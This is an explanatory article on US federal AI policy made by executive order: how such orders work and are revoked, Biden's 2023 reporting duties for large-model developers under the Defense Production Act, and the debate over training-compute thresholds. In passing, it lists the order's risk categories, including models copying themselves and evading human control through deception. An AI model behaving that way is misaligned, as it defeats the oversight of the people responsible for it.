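# US federal AI policy by executive order: its reversals, and the dispute over open release and restriction

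## What can a president do about AI by executive order, and how is an order undone?

Since 2019, presidents have made most US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI), mainly through executive orders. An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies, and it binds only as far as the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power. Donald Trump signed the first major order on AI in February 2019. Joe Biden signed a much longer one in October 2023, which included reporting duties for companies that train very large models. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In June 2026 he signed an order on the most capable models. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release.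 The White House's fact sheet for that order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists the end of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" among Trump's achievements.

These reversals reflect a disagreement about whether federal policy should favour the open release of AI models, which lets anyone run and change them, or limit who may obtain the most capable ones.

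### Whom an order binds

Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue executive orders, and the Constitution does not mention them, but Congress and the courts accept the practice. Historians count George Washington's request that his department heads give him "a clear account" of their affairs among the first orders. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, that an order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power in Article II of the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated to him.

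Executive orders are directed at officials and agencies, and they "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). A president can tell the Commerce Department to write guidance on testing AI models, or tell every agency to appoint an official for AI. But he cannot order OpenAI or Google to hand over test results unless Congress has given him power over companies by statute.

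The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is such a statute. It lets the president allocate materials and facilities, and require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other work. Trump used it in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when he directed the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running. Biden relied on it in 2023 to require AI developers to report to the government.

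An executive order has limited force even over agencies. Modern orders end with standard clauses, and those in Trump's AI order of 23 January 2025 are typical. They require officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and only as far as Congress has provided money. They also give nobody a right to enforce the order in court. If an agency misses a deadline in it, a company or citizen who was counting on the result cannot use the order as grounds to sue.

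### The Youngstown test

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Later courts have leaned more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by how they stand to the will of Congress:

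1. The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its maximum, because he has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a strong presumption in his favour.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president has only his own powers, in what Jackson called "a zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority or where nobody is sure who holds it. Jackson expected events to settle such cases more often than legal theory.
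3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is then "at its lowest ebb", since he has only his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress holds over the matter.

Both phrases are Jackson's, quoted from the text in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. He put Truman in the third category because Congress had already set out ways for the government to seize plants, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in an emergency.

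Courts still apply this test. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down Trump's order to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help to immigration officers. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, and that Congress had not let the president add his own conditions to the grants.

Where Congress has clearly delegated some power, judges ask the narrower question of whether the order fits within that delegation. Richards compares two cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute let the president decide whom to exclude, when, and for how long. In 1996, an appeals court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. The first case concerned national security and foreign affairs, where judges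 give presidents more room than in domestic policy. AI policy involves both areas, so a lawyer's guess about how a court would treat an AI order depends a good deal on which statute the president cites.

### How to undo an order, a regulation and a statute

An executive order remains in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president changes or revokes it. Congress can also cancel its legal effect if the order rests on power that Congress delegated.

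A president can revoke an executive order by issuing a new one, without consulting anyone, giving reasons or waiting. The standard example is a rule about trade unions. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. A president can also revoke his own orders, as Obama did in 2015 when he replaced an earlier one on the government's energy use. Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes a counsellor to George W. Bush who described an order on budget earmarks as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with".

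A final regulation takes longer to undo than an executive order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its decision, both to make a regulation and to repeal one. In 1977 Jimmy Carter's Transportation Department required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Ronald Reagan's appointees took comments and repealed the rule in October 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court set the repeal aside in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, partly because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags.

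A president cannot change a statute by executive order. On 29 September 2026, for example, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. The order exempts existing regulations, contracts and presidential actions, according to the full text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Only Congress can change the definition of AI in federal law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so Trump gave the new term the existing statutory definition and asked his science adviser to draft legislation within 60 days.

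Data centre permits also show that an executive order cannot change a statute. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up the permits, but he needed a bill to change the environmental review statutes behind them. He signed that bipartisan bill on 3 December 2026. Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* describes it as one of the rare cases in which he worked with Democrats instead of using executive orders or Republican votes alone. A successor who wants to undo the new review rules will also need Congress to pass a bill.

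### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, and each can draft a letter, write software and work through a chemistry problem. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but newer models have long since passed it. This change makes rules harder to draft, because they have to define the frontier by something measurable. Biden's lawyers chose the amount of computing that goes into a model. Trump's order of June 2026 instead uses a model's skill at hacking, which the government measures with a classified test.

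Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). During training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces, until it predicts its training data well. For language models, engineers commonly estimate about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Biden's main reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as much. Regulators like this measure largely because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

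An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta has released its Llama models this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has done the same with its models. Other companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Developers lose those controls when they release the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. But open weights also let researchers examine the model's internals and let small firms build on it without depending on a supplier. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", since a developer may publish the weights and keep the training data and code private.

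### The first handover changed little

The White House has changed parties twice since presidents began issuing AI orders. The existing orders stayed in force after the first change, in January 2021, but the second led to revocations in 2025.

Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, neither of which put any duty on private developers. Executive Order 13859, of 11 February 2019, directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to open more federal data and computing power to researchers. It also called for a plan on technical standards and for guidance on how agencies should regulate AI without needless barriers to its use. The White House budget office had 180 days to produce that guidance and issued the final version in November 2020, more than a year late. Executive Order 13960, of 3 December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI outside defence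 and national security. It set nine principles, including accuracy, safety and accountability, and required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses.

On his first day in office, Biden revoked a batch of Trump's orders on federal regulation, but he left both of Trump's AI orders in place, and agencies went on publishing their inventories. In December 2022 Congress required the inventories by statute, so they no longer depended on the order alone. The White House still includes both orders in its list of Trump's AI orders, in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. Officials of either party could accept what the two orders called for, and a president gains little by revoking such orders.

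Trump revoked the 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025, in section 2(ggg) of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The section lists it by number among other revoked orders, on subjects from racial equity to Arctic drilling. In a later White House order rescinding more, Trump put the number of orders and memoranda revoked that day at 78.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 three days before he signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January, though some summaries credit the later order with the revocation. The mistake is understandable, because the later order's opening section says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its entry in the AI policy database AGORA, begins in much the same way. But section 5 of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers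 to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The later order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110.

The sweep also missed an order on data centres for AI, which Biden had signed six days before he left office. Trump revoked it in July 2025 in his own order on the subject.

| Date signed | Order | Aim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019 | 13859 (Trump) | Put AI research, data and standards first in agencies' plans | In force |
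| 3 December 2020 | 13960 (Trump) | Set principles and inventories for agencies' own use of AI | In force |
| 30 October 2023 | 14110 (Biden), "the 2023 order" | Manage AI risks, with reports from developers of large models | Revoked 20 January 2025 by 14148 |
| 14 January 2025 | 14141 (Biden) | Open federal land to AI data centres | Revoked 23 July 2025 by 14318 |
| 20 January 2025 | 14148 (Trump) | Revoke 78 Biden orders and memoranda, including 14110 | In force |
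| 23 January 2025 | 14179 (Trump), "the January 2025 order" | Review measures taken under 14110 and draft an AI action plan | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | 14318 (Trump) | Speed up permits for data centres | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | 14319 (Trump) | Keep models with "ideological biases" out of federal use | In force |
| 23 July 2025 | 14320 (Trump) | Promote exports of American AI technology | In force |
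| 24 November 2025 | 14363 (Trump) | Apply AI to scientific research (the "Genesis Mission") | In force |
| 11 December 2025 | 14365 (Trump), "the December 2025 order" | Counter state AI laws with a national framework | In force |
| 2 June 2026 | 14409 (Trump), "the June 2026 order" | Set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release | In force |
| 29 September 2026 | 14434 (Trump) | Replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in agencies' documents | In force |

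## What did the 2023 order require of companies training large models?

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mostly instructs agencies. In Section 4.2, the part that affected AI developers, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing very large AI models and from owners of very large computing clusters. The Secretary also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train such models. Leading developers had promised in July 2023 to test their models before release, but those promises were voluntary.

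### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The reporting duties applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". Export lawyers call goods dual-use when they have both civilian and military applications, and a foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) of the order sets five conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The model generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data, such as the next word, without people having to label the data.
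- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse, for example, to help with a nerve agent.

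The last condition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. Section 4.2 therefore covered "potential" dual-use foundation models, so a company had to report before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, whether a company had to report depended on the amount of computing.

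### Reports on training, weights and tests

The duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. A week after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on their future large models. They owed the government information on these subjects "on an ongoing basis":

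1. **Training.** Companies had to report current and planned training, including the physical and digital security that protects the training process from sophisticated attackers.
2. **Weights.** They had to say who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model.
3. **Red-team tests.** In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its flaws, often together with its developer. Companies had to send the results and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

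The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to send the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 does not explicitly order companies to run tests, so during this period a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had no result to send.

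The order also required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This applied even to owners who trained no models and only rented the machines out.

### The interim triggers

Biden left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then keep the conditions up to date. In the meantime the order set these triggers:

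- more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train any model;
- more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many, for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA or proteins;
- for a cluster, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with all the machines in one data centre and network links of over 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) between them.

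The order gives no reasons for these numbers. A cluster at the cluster trigger, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the general model trigger of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, and at 40% the same job would take 29 days. The order therefore required owners to report any facility that could train a reportable model in about a month. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for AI training in 2023, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them.

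Few if any models reached the 10^26 threshold at the time. As late as September 2024, Commerce wrote that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The order targeted the next generation of models. Critics such as Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using computing thresholds at all.

### The survey of January 2024 and the proposed rule

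The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. The department assigned this to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries. On 26 January BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

Outsiders at first learned little about what the order required. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, found social media posts from the Commerce Department announcing that companies now had to report, above all on safety tests, but found no published details. The companies' answers were also confidential, because Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it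 would harm the national defence.

BIS set out a permanent system in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. The process would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company emails BIS if it is carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or plans to within six months. The April notice, for example, covers plans up to mid-October.
2. BIS replies with detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
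3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new above the thresholds confirms this every quarter. After seven such confirmations in a row, it can stop writing until it has something to report.

The rule applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including the foreign branches of American companies, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS changed several of the order's triggers:

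| | The order's interim triggers | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
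| Links between machines | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No condition |

The faster networking condition narrowed the rule by leaving out clusters with slower links. Dropping the single data centre condition widened it, because an owner could no longer stay below the trigger by spreading connected machines over several sites. BIS specified "without sparsity" to keep owners from using the higher peak speed that chip makers often advertise, which assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The change from models to training runs left a gap, because the proposal does not explain how to add up several runs on the same model.

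BIS also proposed widening the questions by adding a fourth topic, a catch-all for "other information" on the safety and reliability of these models or on risks to national security. In the proposal's preamble, BIS attributes all four topics to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but that section contains only the first three.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is about 333 hours each for 15 companies.

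The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. Commerce had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order three months later, so the quarterly reports never began.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Instead of owning a cluster, a foreign developer can rent one over the internet from an American company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which lawyers call "infrastructure as a service". Sections 4.2(c) to (e) covered such rentals under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden tied these provisions to the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which dates from April 2015.

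Biden's order also built on one that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, about foreign hackers who rent American servers. Biden's order added AI training. It called for rules that would require cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Each report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the order's threshold for clusters.

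Many foreign customers rent through a foreign reseller instead of directly from the American company. These resellers would have to report such training runs to the American company, which would pass the reports on to Commerce. The company would have to cut off any reseller that did not report. Resellers would also have to check who their foreign customers were and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. Commerce could exempt resellers that followed good security practices.

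Biden only told Commerce to propose these rules for cloud companies, so the companies had no new duty until Commerce made the rules final. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on 29 January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, compares the duties to the "know-your-customer" checks that banks already carry out.

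Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay requiring reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Their advice makes sense, since a foreign developer could otherwise avoid the American reports by renting machines from a provider in another country. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, the date of the copy that AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* uses.

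### Did section 705 of the DPA cover AI reports?

The duties on American developers rested on the Defense Production Act, and Biden's critics argued that he had interpreted the Act too broadly. In the terms of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* opinion, they disputed whether Congress had authorised his action.

Section 4.2(a) invokes the DPA without naming a provision, but Commerce later cited section 705 as its authority. That section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as he finds this "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence clarifying that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

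Presidents have delegated this power to Commerce. According to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), BIS mostly uses it for "industrial base assessments", surveys of industries that matter to defence. Before sending out a survey, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency or other responsible body already has adequate data.

Commerce argued that section 705 covers AI reports because AI had become part of the defence industry's products. Manufacturers already use AI models in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, in equipment that intercepts signals, and in software that detects cyberattacks. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, in case it had to stimulate their development. The government also needed test results, because an unreliable model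 in a weapon could kill people, and security details, because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model. Commerce also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who use such models.

The DPA's definition of national defence helps this argument because it extends well beyond weapons to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* also describes the statute as broad, and the Center for American Progress's *The White House Chapter* lists the DPA among the existing powers a president could use to deal with AI.

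Republican politicians were the first to object that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act (DPA). "There's not a national emergency" on AI, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). This objection is weak because section 705 does not require an emergency, and the DPA's stated purposes include meeting defence needs in peacetime. Other critics argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls both arguments "legally dubious", and the second fits the order badly because section 4.2(a) only collected information.

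The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls the order "clearly an overreach" because nobody had yet proved AI vital to the national defence. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes a fuller legal argument. She accepts that section 705 is worded broadly, but stresses that the president may collect information only to enforce or administer the DPA. Presidents have used the Act to get goods made and delivered, from Korean War materials to COVID-19 vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and in her view the reports would help officials design future regulation more than they would help secure goods for defence. She adds that courts want a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it, and cites the 1996 case on federal contractors who replaced strikers.

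Her claim that Biden was targeting "generic societal harms" is weakly supported, because the passages she quotes about discrimination, disinformation and the labelling of AI content come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2(a) itself refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure. She also thinks courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her dispute with Biden is therefore more about the reasons he gave than about whether the DPA can apply to AI developers at all.

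Commerce's statements give her some support, though. In its press release on the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) spoke of models that can withstand cyberattacks and carry a limited risk of misuse, language a safety regulator could also have used. A question about whether a model can copy itself is also very different from the usual survey questions about staff, supply chains and production.

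Mehra also suggests that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency can exercise power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Courts have mostly used the doctrine against agency regulations, and she offers no figure for the cost of the reports. BIS estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would have made great economic significance hard to prove.

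A more serious problem for Biden's side is that the reporting duty had no end date. The Institute for Law & AI points out that earlier surveys under section 705 captured an industry at one moment, and that BIS had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. Biden wanted reports on an "ongoing basis", and the proposed rule would have required a company to report for as long as it exceeded the thresholds. The Institute also notes that George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". His remark has no legal force, and Congress expressly approved industry studies eleven years later, though a study normally ends. Based on the text and past practice, the permanent quarterly system would have been easier to challenge than the single survey of January 2024, which looks fairly safe.

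No court ruled on the question. The Institute knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its memo in 2024, and after the revocation there was no longer a duty to challenge. Biden's use of the DPA may still matter as a precedent. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that this use makes it harder for an AI company to claim that the statute does not cover AI at all. He also notes that Congress had extended the DPA through September 2026. The president keeps the information powers in Section 705 for two years after the DPA lapses, longer than most of the Act remains in force.

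### No licence and no power to block a release

Section 4.2 did not require a licence to train or release a model. A company could release a model on the day it sent its reports to Commerce, even if the red-team results were alarming. The section gave Commerce no power to reject a company's safety measures or order changes to a model. The order also did not forbid anyone to publish weights, and Biden asked only for a public consultation on the subject.

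The order asked NIST for "guidelines and best practices" that would promote agreed industry standards, but it did not require models to meet them before release. Some descriptions suggest that it did. The National Taxpayers Union, for example, mentions standards to ensure that AI tools are "safe and reliable" before public release. The Institute for Law & AI also distinguishes tracking models from licensing them, and counts section 4.2 as tracking. It expects that a full licensing system would need new legislation from Congress.

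The government could still have acted on what it learned. Commerce mentioned investing in the defence industry, supporting particular kinds of models, and taking steps to prevent theft or misuse. But the government would have needed some other legal power to stop a release, because a company that reported a dangerous model and released it anyway would have complied with section 4.2. A company that refused to report risked prosecution, since the DPA provides criminal penalties for people who defy it.

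## How does a training-compute threshold work, and does it catch the right models?

Under the 2023 order, whether a company had to report a model depended mostly on how many operations the company used, or planned to use, to train it. Developers can estimate that number from the model's design or from the machines that train it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The estimate from the model's design is C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that the 6 is the number of operations for each parameter and token. Two are for the prediction, which multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. The other four are for the correction, where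 two pass the error back to the previous layer and two calculate how the parameter should change. If engineers freeze a parameter so that training doesn't change it, the last two aren't needed and the total falls to four.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the 2023 order's threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It was one of the largest open models of its time, but its training compute was still well below the threshold.

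The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that compare tokens with one another, which increase in number as texts get longer. A detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B comes to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the formula misses little. But it needs adjusting for a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the model. For these models, N includes only the parameters used for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of what a conventional model of the same size would need.

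The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the training time in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually reach. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the training would have taken about 67 days. By the same calculation, a cluster at the order's trigger would need 12 days at full utilisation, or 29 days at 40%, to reach 10^26 operations.

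When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results differ by a factor of two at most. That is close enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but the gap matters near the threshold. One method could put a model at 7 × 10^25 and the other at 1.4 × 10^26, and its developer would have a reason to report the lower figure. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both.

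Regulators must also decide which computation to count, because training now has several stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text, and in post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse dangerous requests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more computation and other companies often repeat it on the same model. A year later Heim co-wrote the European study, which recommends counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had released models specialised in reasoning, and only DeepSeek had published much about how it trained them.

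### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute reduces a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and that a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. They admit that each of these relationships is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Their case for a compute threshold rests mainly on its practical advantages.

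One of these is timing, because a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run has to plan it and so knows roughly how much compute it will use. Erben and colleagues think companies can usually tell a few weeks before pre-training starts whether a model will exceed a threshold. A government that learns this early can ask about security while there is still time to protect the weights, but it cannot learn much about what the model will do because the model does not exist yet.

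Large training runs are also hard to hide. They occupy thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company can estimate a customer's usage from billing and performance records without looking at the data or the model. A developer could use less compute to stay under the threshold, but the same methods would then normally produce a weaker model. A developer could still evade detection by splitting the work among several cloud companies, and a cloud company that trains its own models has no independent supplier to check its figures.

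Decentralised training, which spreads a training run over machines in many places, could make the run harder to detect. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raised this problem soon after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, suits decentralised training because the machines need to exchange updates less often.

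The third advantage is that a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and excluding salaries and earlier experiments. At the same price and 40% utilisation, the cost is about $125 million. Either sum is far beyond the budget of a university laboratory or a typical start-up. This protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. If that continues, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $26 million in 2027.

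Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". They would use a threshold to determine which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely, then use tests of each model to determine which safeguards it needs. A developer should be able to drop a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. Having to register a harmless model takes a little of a company's time, whereas a mistaken ban on deployment could do real damage.

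Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of compute thresholds, accepts them for the 2023 order, whose basic aim was to get a few leading companies talking to the government. It expects them to fail in any law that imposes real costs on developers. Some critics and defenders of thresholds therefore agree about the order but disagree about how much more regulation a government should base on the same threshold.

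### Hooker's case against

Hooker (2024) made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concluded that they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast.

Her main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score for a model of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better training data and new training methods each explain part of the improvement.

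These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they measure size in parameters. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama. By the 6ND formula, Falcon therefore took only about five times as much compute. Both models are also far below 10^25, so they show that compute is a poor guide to quality among ordinary models but are weaker evidence about the few largest ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues, in defense of thresholds, that although some small models outperform larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. That was true when the article was published, but later models have weakened the pattern.

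Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified the numbers is harder to answer. Neither the 2023 order nor the European Union's AI Act explained why its threshold was not higher or lower. She doubted that anyone could, since researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The order's lower threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, supports her view. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on them.

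She also pointed out that the compute count does not change when a developer makes a model safer. If two companies use the same amount of compute and only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the threshold treats both models the same. That is a serious defect in a rule about who may release a model, but it matters less in a reporting rule, because the reports can show the difference.

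### Efficiency and the moving frontier

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. For language models, researchers have estimated a saving of roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026. A company could then build a model as capable as the ones the order was meant to cover while using less than 4% of the threshold.

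The threefold figure is rough. Testing efficiency on the largest models would mean training them several times with different methods, which Erben and colleagues note almost nobody can afford.

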